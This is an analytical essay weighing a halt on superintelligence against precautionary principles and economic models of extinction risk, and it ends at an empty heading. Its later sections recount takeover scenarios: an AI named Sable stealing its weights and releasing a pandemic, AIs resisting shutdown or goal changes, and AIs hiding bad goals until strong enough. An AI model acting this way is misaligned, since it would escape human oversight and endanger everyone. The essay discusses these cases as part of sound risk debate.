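A 1 percent risk of extinction each year leaves about a 37 percent chance of surviving a century (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). Even if the risk is one in ten thousand per exposure, the chance of survival falls below half after about 7,000 exposures. Taleb and colleagues point out that whatever makes one such gamble seem reasonable will make the next seem reasonable too.

A reform that fails half the time can be a much safer policy than a gamble that fails 1 percent of the time, if a legislature can repeal the reform but nobody can undo the gamble's failure. If a country tries up to five versions of the reform, and their chances are independent, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one will work. The failures may do harm, but the country survives to try again. Repeating the gamble enough times makes ruin likely.

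Taleb and colleagues conclude that anyone who keeps taking small risks of ruin will eventually go bust with probability 1. That holds if the risk stays the same, but not necessarily if it shrinks. If the risk is 1 percent in the first year and falls by a tenth every year after that, the chance of surviving forever is about 90 percent. Marks is in effect hoping for something like this. And if superintelligence is a single leap, the risk is taken only once (*n* = 1), so repetition adds nothing to the danger. The argument is strongest against an industry that keeps releasing more capable systems without making each release safer than the one before.

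The same paper goes further and treats extinction as an infinite harm because it lasts forever, so that any probability of it outweighs every finite benefit. On this view, weighing costs and benefits is pointless, and whoever proposes an action must show with near-certainty that it is safe. But every course of action, including a halt, leaves some chance of extinction, if only from an asteroid. The expected loss is then infinite for every option, so comparing expected losses can't show which is better. The argument from repeated exposure doesn't need infinities, and it is enough to justify a stricter standard for risks of ruin, though not an unlimited one.

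Taleb and colleagues restrict their precautionary principle to harms that could spread through a whole system. They exempt small-scale nuclear power because an accident would do mostly local damage, but they would severely limit genetically modified crops, which can spread and cross-breed with wild plants. They also think doubt about scientific models calls for more caution, because a wrong model may underestimate the danger.

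Farmers have since grown genetically modified crops on a vast scale without causing the ruin the paper warned of. The paper had already answered this objection by arguing that surviving a round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe. This is true of roulette, where everyone knows there is a bullet. But people disagree about whether a new technology carries a comparable danger, and a principle that discounts nearly all reassuring experience can't help them find out.

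### Jonas and Gardiner on the worst case

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who taught in New York, reached a similar rule without mathematics. He forbade anyone to gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole", as quoted in the Claremont Review of Books. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), he observed that earlier moral philosophers had all assumed that human nature was fixed and that human action had a short reach. He thought modern technology had changed this and that ethics needed new principles.

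People may risk their own lives, but in Jonas's view nobody may risk everyone's. He allowed leaders to take enormous risks to prevent a greater evil, but not to improve lives that were already tolerable. A developer who mainly hopes to make people richer would fail this test, but one who sincerely believed that humanity would soon die out without superintelligence might pass it.

The word "essence" makes Jonas's rule much broader than a ban on risking extinction. H. L. A. Hart's objection to Patrick Devlin applies here. If any deep change in human life destroys the human essence by definition, the rule could forbid almost anything new. Advocates of a halt can avoid this problem by relying only on the part of the rule about humanity's existence.

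Jonas also recommended a "heuristic of fear", which gives gloomy forecasts more weight than hopeful ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports the objection that people who keep discounting evidence on one side will form a distorted picture of the world and may do more harm than good. Some philosophers reply that scientists want to know what is true, while regulators can act on a warning without believing it, much as people leave a building when the fire alarm rings.

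The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has tried to specify when people should let the worst case decide. He starts from a rule called maximin, which tells them to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied everywhere, this is foolish. If one option yields either 7 or 6 units of benefit and another yields either 15 or 5, maximin selects the first, even though the second risks only one unit for the chance of a much better result. Drawing on John Rawls, Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions:

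- Nobody can estimate the probabilities with much confidence.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that the rule rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

Gardiner gives buying insurance as an everyday example. Extinction clearly meets the third condition, and expert estimates vary widely, which suggests that superintelligence meets the first. Whether the threat is realistic depends on evidence about AI.

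The second condition is hard for advocates of a halt to meet. Most people in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey saw scientific progress as a good reason to build superhuman AI, and someone with an incurable disease may care about little else. Gardiner's rule also requires the cautious option to be acceptable, and critics of a halt deny that it is. So the rule can't justify a halt without other premises. Advocates have a more modest alternative. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* explains that people can reasonably give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the probabilities. People who do this would want stronger evidence of safety when the risk is extinction, but they could still count the benefits.

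Statements of precaution differ on who bears the burden of proof. The 1992 Rio Declaration bars governments from citing scientific uncertainty to postpone cost-effective environmental protection, but it doesn't require anyone to prove that an activity is safe. The 1998 Wingspread statement, drafted by about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists, puts the burden on whoever proposes the activity. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence goes further, because developers would also have to persuade most scientists and the public.

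### Wildavsky on safety through error

Four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the Berkeley political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979) that demanding proof of safety makes people less safe. First models are rarely reliable, he wrote, and they become safer because people use them and fix what goes wrong. The steam engine could never have passed a test that allowed no errors. Proving that no harm will occur also takes a lot of resources, because someone has to rule out one imagined accident after another, and this leaves a society with fewer resources to deal with an accident nobody imagined.

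Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means preventing harms, from resilience, which means recovering from them. He thought people should use both, guarding against the most likely or most dangerous harms and relying on variety to cope with the rest. He opposed a ban on nuclear power but said he would want to limit it if it ever looked likely to dominate the energy supply.

If Wildavsky is right, regulators bear a burden of proof too, because they have to show that preventing an error is worth more than what people would have learned from it. This is a powerful objection to strict precaution about ordinary technologies, but it has much less force against precaution about extinction, because extinction would destroy the resilience he wanted to rely on.

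In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) accepted that when the slightest error could cause catastrophe, people must anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover". But they worried that possible nightmares are limitless, and that a government could use up its resources on disasters that would never have happened. A decade later, in *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky still agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, though he thought resilience was usually better.

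*Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, applies Wildavsky's ideas to AI. It argues that people have to search for safety rather than simply choose it, and that this search can't be separated from progress in AI. The essay relies on his claim that a system stays stable as a whole only if its parts take risks, and concludes from this that open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, should be central to any safety strategy.

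Trial and error isn't safe for every kind of AI. It requires that one part can fail without bringing down the whole, but people can copy a model across the world in hours, and its makers can't then recall it. Taleb and colleagues agree with Wildavsky that people learn how to improve from local failures, but add that nobody learns anything from a global one. Open-source development is a good way to find faults in systems that can do only limited damage, but not to find out whether a system can do unlimited damage.

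### Precautions that carry their own risks

A ban can also lead people to switch to something worse. According to Contemporary Thinkers, Wildavsky warned that if governments banned slightly toxic chemicals with long records of use, manufacturers might replace them with chemicals that people knew much less about.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed this kind of worry into a general objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He argued that the principle in its strong form forbids every option, because regulating, doing nothing and everything in between all carry some risk. It appears to give clear advice only because people overlook some of the dangers. For example, a country that rejects nuclear power for fear of accidents may burn more coal, and coal smoke kills people even in normal operation. If Sunstein is right, neither side can win by making the other prove its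 case, and anyone who proposes a halt must compare its dangers with those of carrying on.

Taleb and colleagues reply that Sunstein fails to separate local harm from global ruin. They say that arguing poor countries need genetically modified crops to prevent famine is like urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. The comparison is unfair to the hungry, because the danger they face is certain and the danger from the crops is speculative. But the distinction is sound, and Sunstein later proposed an "anti-catastrophe principle" for the worst risks. His objection is therefore strongest against a halt that could itself lead to total collapse. If a halt would cause only repairable harms, its supporters can admit those harms and still apply a stricter standard to superintelligence.

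Taleb and colleagues are wary of preventive measures because adding something new to control a danger may create further dangers. They would rather remove the dangerous activity. A halt would remove the largest training runs, but enforcing it worldwide would mean adding inspectors, surveillance and perhaps the threat of force.

### Could a far-fetched danger justify a ban?

If any chance of extinction were enough to forbid an action, people could forbid anything by inventing a story in which it ends the world. The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out in 2002 that they could forbid the precaution in the same way. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom AEI quotes, similarly regards extinction from AI as one distant possibility among many and thinks that the mere possibility should not impress anyone.

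Supporters of precaution usually answer by setting a minimum standard of plausibility. Gardiner counts only realistic threats. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar proposal from David Resnik, who would require scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, even if it is very unlikely. The people raising the alarm must therefore explain how the harm could come about before developers have to show that it won't.

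The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, shows how developers can meet their part of the burden. Before it opened in 2008, critics feared that its collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, and some went to court to stop it. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing collisions at least as energetic for billions of years without destroying the Earth. Superintelligence has no such natural record, so nobody can reassure people about it in this way. If the warning is plausible, developers therefore have much more to prove, although the missing record doesn't make the danger real.

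### Conservatives for and against the leap

Conservatives who share Burke's caution can draw different conclusions from it, and some would refuse to build superintelligence at all. Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed the 2025 Statement. Burke would not suggest a project until he could see how to correct it, and nobody has shown how to correct a superintelligence that has escaped human control.

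The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott argued in his 1956 essay *On Being Conservative* that innovation brings certain losses and only possible gains, so the innovator must show that a change will do good on the whole. He also preferred small changes that respond to a particular defect. A company that wants to build AI that is better than people at nearly everything is proposing one of the largest changes imaginable.

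Other conservatives would rather regulate harms as they appear. AEI criticises a 2024 California safety bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, for trusting a government committee to choose the right precautions. This position also has roots in Burke, who distrusted politicians who reasoned from abstract theory, and extinction by AI is still known only from theory. Courts and regulators already know how to deal with fraud and defective products, and they can adjust the rules as cases come in. Such a conservative may see a worldwide ban as the real utopian scheme. Oakeshott also offers some support, because he saw nothing inconsistent in being conservative about government and radical about almost everything else.

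Regulating harms as they appear has made cars, medicines and aircraft much safer, though some early users were killed or badly injured. This policy is sensible for any AI system whose worst failure would leave courts and regulators still working. It comes too late for a system whose first great failure might leave nobody to correct it, and Burke's demand to see the means of correction in advance supports refusing to build such a system. Conservatives who agree on this may still disagree about what they are trying to conserve. Someone who wants to preserve a world that humans run will see superintelligence as the revolution, while someone who wants to preserve free enterprise and limited government may see the ban that way.

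## How much risk would justify stopping

A person who accepts a stricter standard for irreversible risks still has to decide how much risk is too much. The limit can't be zero, because a halt has dangers of its own, and superintelligence might cure diseases that kill people every day. Economists usually make such choices by measuring costs and benefits in the same unit. The few who have tried this with AI set the limit anywhere from under 2 percent to more than 90 percent, mostly because they make different assumptions about the value of wealth, long life and future people.

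### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, asks how long a society should keep running an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. In his first model, each year of using the AI raises consumption by 10 percent, about five times the usual American growth rate, and adds a 1 percent chance of extinction. Jones admits that the risk figures are "completely made up".

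The answer depends on how much people value being alive compared with being richer. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A society should keep using the AI as long as

$$\delta \times v \le g$$

where *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction, *v* is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption, and *g* is the growth rate. At today's *v* of 6, a 1 percent risk costs 6 percent of a year's consumption and the AI adds 10 percent, so using it is worthwhile. If the risk were 2 percent, the cost would be 12 percent, and the society should never switch the AI on.

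As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from another dollar. Economists use a number, *γ*, to describe how fast the gains from wealth shrink. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. In that case, the society runs the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. If *γ* is 2, wellbeing can't rise above a certain level, however rich people get. The society then stops after four and a half years and accepts a total risk of about 4 percent.

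In his second model, Jones treats AI as a single gamble and calculates the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. He assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year.

| What success brings | *γ* = 1.01 | *γ* = 2 | *γ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10 percent growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
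| Unlimited consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2, unlimited wealth would justify a risk of only about 7 percent because it would add little to wellbeing. In Jones's figures, wellbeing today is 6 on a scale that stops at 7. With ordinary growth, it would move closer to 7 anyway, averaging about 6.5 over the future as Jones weights it. Unlimited wealth therefore adds only half a point out of 7, or about 7 percent.

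Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than wealth does, because extra years of life aren't subject to the limit on what money can buy. If AI also halved the death rate, life expectancy in Jones's model would rise from 100 to 200 years, and the acceptable risk for *γ* = 2 would rise from 4.9 to 29 percent. Roussel and colleagues report that experts' median forecasts of extinction are often around 5 percent. That is roughly the highest risk acceptable in the model for growth alone when *γ* is 2, but far below what would be acceptable for much longer lives.

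Two people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about a halt because they expect different medical advances. But only the years of life that superintelligence alone could provide should count in its favour. If researchers could find many of the same cures with narrower AI, which most proposals for a halt would permit, the acceptable risk would fall towards the values in the upper rows of the table.

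Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out the possibility of making AI safer by waiting. Tom Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds pauses and growth from sources other than AI to the model, which weakens the case for accepting high risks. After Houlden corrected an error in his code, the results supported a pause in some cases where they had not before.

### What reducing the risk is worth

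In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones uses some of the same reasoning to estimate how much a society should pay for safety. He starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5 percent of GDP every year to remove it could be worthwhile.

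For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. His full model accounts for the possibility that safety spending may not work very well. In most of the cases he tries, it still supports spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year, around $300 billion for the United States, even if future generations are given no weight.

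Money may not be enough, since some safety research also needs time. A halt could provide that time. By Jones's rough arithmetic, Americans should be willing to give up to about a year's output for a halt that lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Few plausible estimates of the economic cost of a short pause come near that. But this calculation leaves out the people who would die during the halt and whom superintelligence might have saved.

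### Bostrom on people now alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did as much as anyone to make people worry about AI, through his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He surprised many readers by arguing in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people now alive may have good reason to hurry to build superintelligence. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die too unless medicine improves enormously.

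Bostrom considers only the interests of existing people, who he assumes would live 40 more years on average without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A launch with probability *x* of killing everyone then raises average life expectancy if

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

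This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If success would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33 percent.

In Bostrom's more realistic models, people can wait while researchers make AI safer, and he doesn't conclude that they should accept a 97 percent risk of extinction. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than it lowers people's chance of living to see the benefits. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting the first year lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. But Bostrom's assumptions imply that 2.5 percent of people die in that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting also lowers people's chance of living to see the benefits by about 2 points. The best wait is eight months in this case, and more than nine years if the risk starts at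 50 percent.

The results depend heavily on the assumptions. In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk is 50 percent and falls by 1 percent of its value each year, it is best to launch at once. If people also care 3 percent less about each successive year, they should wait 29 years, because they place less value on the distant centuries that success would bring. If, in addition, life after superintelligence would be twice as good, they should again launch at once.

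In a later version, Bostrom assumes that safety researchers will learn fastest once they can study the finished system. He therefore recommends developing it quickly and then pausing, usually for months or a few years, before using it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This supports pausing late in development rather than now. It also requires people to keep the finished system under control while they study it, and Yudkowsky's worry that a clever AI could recognise a test fully applies at that stage.

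Bostrom's model also overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It gets its yearly death rate of 2.5 percent by spreading deaths evenly over an average of 40 remaining years. The actual rate is a little under 0.8 percent, or 170,000 deaths a day, because most people are far from old age. With a yearly rate of 1 percent, the same formula gives a recommended wait of about eight and a half years in the case where Bostrom gets eight months.

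### Replies to Bostrom

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that a successful superintelligence could greatly extend people's lives. But in *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, he objects that Bostrom replaces people's actual preferences with a calculation about their wellbeing. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

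Bostrom discussed similar objections with readers of an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said he doesn't endorse the view that only existing people matter, but thinks it may be one part of a sensible view and that philosophers should work out what it implies. That is a fair reason to do the analysis, but it also means that the waiting times in his tables can't serve as advice to governments, and the paper doesn't recommend a policy.

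One reader pointed out that the simplest model treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to a certainty that 97 percent of people die. The reader argued that killing 97 percent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years would be monstrous, and that the gamble is worse because it would probably leave no survivors to start again. Bostrom answered that there may be moral reasons to treat killing people by lottery differently from allowing technology to progress. Jones's model also treats the two risks as equal, though Jones notes that many people would not. Both models therefore leave out the difference between a disaster that some people survive and one that nobody does, and the case for a halt depends on that difference.

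Averages also don't show who gains and who loses. Bostrom expects old, sick and poor people to benefit from an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Jones also finds that poorer people should be more willing to take the risk. Both conclusions assume that these people would receive the treatments. Suppose only a tenth of people did, and the rest kept their 40 years. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, which on Bostrom's simplest test would still justify a risk of up to 77 percent, even though nine people in ten would take that risk without gaining any extra years.

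### A five-year halt worked through

A simplified example shows what a halt has to achieve. Suppose that launching superintelligence today carries a 20 percent risk of extinction, that success would give everyone alive a very long life, and that 1 percent of people die each year that the launch is delayed.

1. If developers launch today, each person has an 80 percent chance of getting the long life.
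2. After a five-year halt, 0.99 multiplied by itself five times, or about 95.1 percent of those people, will still be alive.
3. If the risk has by then fallen to *r*, each person's chance of getting the long life is 0.951 × (1 − *r*).
4. The halt helps people now alive if 0.951 × (1 − *r*) is greater than 0.80, which means that *r* must be below about 15.9 percent.

To be worthwhile, the halt must therefore remove about a fifth of the risk. This calculation leaves out the value of the years people live during the halt. Including it would make a halt look slightly better, because people whom a failed launch would have killed would get up to five more years. In the same example, if the risk today were below 4.9 percent, no five-year halt would be worthwhile for people now alive, even if it made superintelligence perfectly safe.

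### Counting future generations

Future generations would lose almost everything if humanity went extinct, but a five-year delay in superintelligence would barely affect them. Let *F* be the total value of their lives divided by that of everyone now alive. Launching today is worth 0.80 × (1 + *F*), and launching after the halt is worth (1 − *r*) × (0.951 + *F*). As *F* grows, a much smaller reduction in risk is enough to justify the halt.

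| Value of future generations (*F*) | The risk must fall from 20% to below | Required cut, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 4.1 |
| 1 | 18.0% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 19.6% | 0.4 |
| 100 | 19.96% | 0.04 |

Another of Bostrom's readers reran his model assuming that people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the case where Bostrom recommends waiting eight months, these people would wait 11 years and could still expect to live about 1,000 more years.

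Jones seems to find the opposite. When AI both brings unlimited consumption and halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk from about 30 percent to more than 90 percent. The results differ because Jones compares using AI now with never using it. In his model, permanently refusing AI would deprive every later generation of longer lives, whereas a five-year wait would not. Concern for future people is therefore a strong reason to prefer a pause to an immediate launch, but it can also be a reason against a permanent ban.

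Some philosophers have given the future a far higher value than any in the table. Häggström cites Bostrom's 2013 claim that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. If that were right, almost any halt would be worth almost any sacrifice. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks such estimates are far too high, and gives several reasons in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) and *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024).

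Thorstad argues that a dangerous future makes preventing extinction now less valuable. If every century carries a 20 percent risk of extinction, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries on average. Eliminating the risk in this century alone would raise the average to five, and one extra century is valuable but not astronomically so. To have an even chance of lasting the billion years that Parfit imagined, humanity would need to get the risk down to about one in 14 million per century and keep it there. Thorstad sees little reason to expect such a fall.

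He also objects that the largest estimates assume people will have as many descendants as the available planets or energy could support. Birth rates have fallen in most of the world as people have become richer, and people with plenty of room may still want small families.

One possible answer is that superintelligence could make later centuries safe, for example by helping to prevent wars and pandemics. Someone who wants to delay superintelligence until it is safe can use this answer, but it is awkward for someone who wants to ban superintelligence forever. Thorstad's criticism seriously weakens the claim that even a tiny reduction in risk justifies a halt. It weakens the example above much less, because that example assumes only that future generations matter as much as people now alive, which halves the risk reduction needed to justify a five-year halt.

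Governments may not need the astronomical argument. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, warn that acting on it would require extreme sacrifices from people today, which no democracy could accept as policy. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones's work on spending supports this argument.

### The value of waiting for information

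These calculations all use fixed estimates of the danger, but people may learn more about it. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why the prospect of learning more matters when one of the choices is irreversible. Suppose a government can flood a valley to build a dam worth $20 million, or $18 million if it waits a year. The unflooded valley is equally likely to be worth nothing or $30 million, and a survey will show which within the year.

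The valley is worth $15 million on average, so a simple comparison favours building the dam now. But if the government waits, it can choose after learning what the valley is worth. Half the time the valley proves worthless, and the government builds the dam and gets $18 million. Otherwise it keeps the valley, which is worth $30 million. Waiting yields $24 million on average, so it is better than building now, even though the government's best guess is that the dam is worth more than the valley. Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of keeping a choice open until information arrives "quasi-option value".

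The argument holds only if the government can't get the valley back once it has flooded it, can still build the dam after waiting, and the survey goes ahead in the meantime. If superintelligence might cause extinction, it clearly resembles the dam, but it is less clear that a halt resembles waiting.

A halt is much easier to reverse than extinction, because a legislature can repeal it and engineers can restart their computers. But it isn't fully reversible. People who die while waiting for AI's benefits lose their chance for good, a country may not regain a lead over its rivals, and a temporary ban may outlast the reasons for it. A short halt with a review date meets the first condition fairly well, unlike a prohibition that nobody intends to reconsider. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence proposes a ban that falls in between, because new evidence could produce the scientific consensus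 required to lift it.

The second condition is harder to judge. Researchers could use a halt to study existing models and learn how to control them. But if Bostrom is right that they will learn most from the finished system, halting now would delay much of what they would learn, as well as the danger. The best time to halt would then be later, provided that people still could.

How much researchers would learn during a halt is mostly guesswork. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models a laboratory that uses all its computing power for safety research for several months before resuming development. In a scenario based on forecasters' judgments, development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible loss of control, and one version of the safety-first plan lowers this to 8 percent. But the plan succeeds only if safety research is productive enough,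 and nobody has measured how much a month of it reduces the risk. If the reduction is very small, even a long halt may fail the test in the five-year example. A halt that also stopped safety research would be worse, because people would bear the harms of waiting and learn almost nothing.

### The same calculation for a hospital reform

Suppose a country wants to reform its hospitals. An ordinary year is worth 10 points to its citizens. A successful reform would raise this to 11, and a failed one would lower it to 9 for five years, after which the government would repeal it and try one other version. Each attempt has a 20 percent chance of failing, and the government considers the next 40 years.

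If the government goes ahead now, it has an 80 percent chance of gaining 40 points, which is worth 32 on average. If the first attempt fails, citizens lose 5 points over five years. The second attempt is then worth 27 points on average (an 80 percent chance of gaining 35, less a 20 percent chance of losing 5), so a failed start still leads to an average gain of 22. The 20 percent chance of a failed start adds 4.4 points, for a total of 36.4. If the government could instead study the problem for five years and make success certain, it would gain only 35 points, so it should go ahead now and fix whatever goes wrong.

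Now suppose that nobody could repeal a failed reform, and that citizens would stay 1 point worse off for all 40 years. Going ahead now would be worth only 24 points, less than waiting. Nobody dies in this version and the chance of failure is the same as before, but the government should wait because it could no longer end the harm or try again. If failure killed everyone, each failure would lose 400 points, and going ahead now would lose 48 points on average.

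On these figures, going ahead now is at least as good as waiting for certain success if the chance of failure is at most 25 percent when the government can repeal the reform and try again, about 6 percent when failure is permanent but mild, and about 1 percent when failure means extinction.

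## Whether superintelligence could cause total collapse

Unlike in the hospital example, the chance of failure with superintelligence is unknown. People who have studied the question for years put the chance of an AI catastrophe anywhere from well under 1 percent to more than 99 percent. The third premise of the case for a halt is only that developing superintelligence *may* destroy a society's means of correction, which is a weaker claim than the higher estimates. Those means could be lost through extinction, a takeover that leaves people alive, or a slow loss of control that nobody intends.

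### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make the best-known case for the premise in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. A sympathetic but exasperated review, The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, picks out three premises that the book defends at length:

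1. A superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to.
2. It would almost certainly want something that destroys humanity as a side effect.
3. No existing plan would prevent this.

The reviewer adds two more premises that the book needs but barely defends: that nobody can build superintelligence soon without giving it long-term goals of its own, and that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), finds another hidden premise, that AI will leap suddenly from below human ability to far above it. The argument also assumes that current methods can produce superintelligence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument the way engineers set out a safety case, with this assumption as the first step.

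### Could it defeat humanity?

MIRI's *The Problem* compares superintelligence with a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, doing about two centuries of thinking every week. MIRI accepts that waiting for experiments would slow the AI down. But designers of space probes also can't run many tests, and they manage by planning carefully and running cheap simulations first.

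The Argument compares adults trying to contain a superintelligence to a five-year-old trying to fool a parent about spilt superglue. The child can't succeed, because children that age don't know which clues reveal what happened.

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) objects that intelligence isn't the same as power. In a story from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an AI called Sable steals its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), gets access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Each step is a chance to stop it. Companies could guard the weights better, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheaper AI models could watch Sable's messages for signs of scheming. Billions of other capable AI agents might also exist by then, and some might help defend people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people wouldn't know how to keep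 those agents on humanity's side either.

The book is convincing about a mature superintelligence but much less convincing about the first systems slightly better than people, which might need years of laboratory work to invent a new weapon. But its title also claims more than the case for a halt requires. According to Collier, most people who work on AI safety agree that a superintelligence could take over the world and would be inclined to, but disagree more about whether extinction would follow. People who survived a takeover but had no power would still be unable to undo it.

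### Would it want something lethal?

People can usefully describe the chess program Stockfish as wanting to win, because it defends its queen and changes its plans when an opponent blocks them. "Wanting" in this sense needn't involve feelings. MIRI argues that any system good at long, difficult tasks must persist in the same way, and will therefore treat a shutdown or a change to its goals as another obstacle. More resources and control also help with almost any goal. Such an AI could kill people without hating them, by taking the materials they depend on, heating the planet with its machinery, or making sure that nobody builds a rival.

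One objection is that companies could build a much better ChatGPT that answers hard questions without having any aims of its own. According to The Argument, most of the intelligent disagreement with the book is about this point. The objection has weakened since companies began selling agents that work on a task for hours or days. Nielsen (2025) predicted in *ASI existential risk* that the market would reward AI that can act for itself, because this improves personal assistants, trading systems and military robots. Critics now have to argue that developers can make an AI persist with the tasks people give it without making it persist in anything else.

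Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to end up with the wrong goals because nobody writes its goals down. A training algorithm adjusts billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, but many sets of goals could produce the same behaviour during training. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but gave them a love of ice cream.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) think the comparison between evolution and AI training fails. They founded Mechanize, an AI company, so they have a commercial interest in the answer, but their point is good. Evolution could shape the brain only through the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life, whereas training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think training is more like upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending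 money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

Barnett and colleagues also complain that nothing could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. Millions of people use AI every day and hardly ever catch it plotting against them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model trained to sound friendly will sound friendly whatever its goals are. Barnett and colleagues answer that, by the same reasoning, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

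Good behaviour is some evidence of good goals, and the comparison with evolution proves little. But the comparison with upbringing isn't very reassuring, because most, but not all, children of honest parents turn out honest, and a reader of the essay pointed out that even one superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous. The debate leaves the book's "almost certainly" unproven, but it doesn't show that the danger is negligible.

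### Could any existing plan prevent it?

How fast AI improves partly determines whether developers can learn enough from weaker systems before they make an irreversible mistake. Collier argues that if progress is continuous, people will have more than one chance to get it right, and complains that the book devotes only two sentences to a sudden leap. Yudkowsky denies that his argument depends on one. He and Soares compare the problem to raising dragons, which will be able to burn the city once grown, whether that takes a day or a decade. Barnett and colleagues instead compare powerful AI to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. They expect AI systems to pass through similar intermediate levels of power, where people can notice problems and fix them.

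More time helps only if the problems are visible, and an AI with the wrong goals might behave well until it was strong enough to win. Yudkowsky compares this to a thief who repays ten dollars to get a billion. Slow progress is therefore reassuring to the extent that researchers can detect deception, which they can now do only imperfectly.

Many AI companies favour having AI do much of the safety research. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI clever enough to solve the safety problem would be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell good solutions from bad ones. Kraus finds it hard to rule out an AI that is both clever enough to be useful and safe to work with. In mathematics, people now rely on computer programs to check proofs that AI has found. But nobody has defined safe goals precisely enough for a program to check, so this method may not work for safety research.

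Yudkowsky argues against waiting for more evidence by comparing AI to a plane. If the plane has an even chance of crashing, he says, people should ground it first and investigate afterwards. That's clearly right for an even chance, but much less clear for one in a thousand. Barrett and colleagues add that to justify the worldwide treaty Yudkowsky and Soares want, anyone who accepts the whole argument must also show that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that governments must adopt it now.

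### Danger from people who control it

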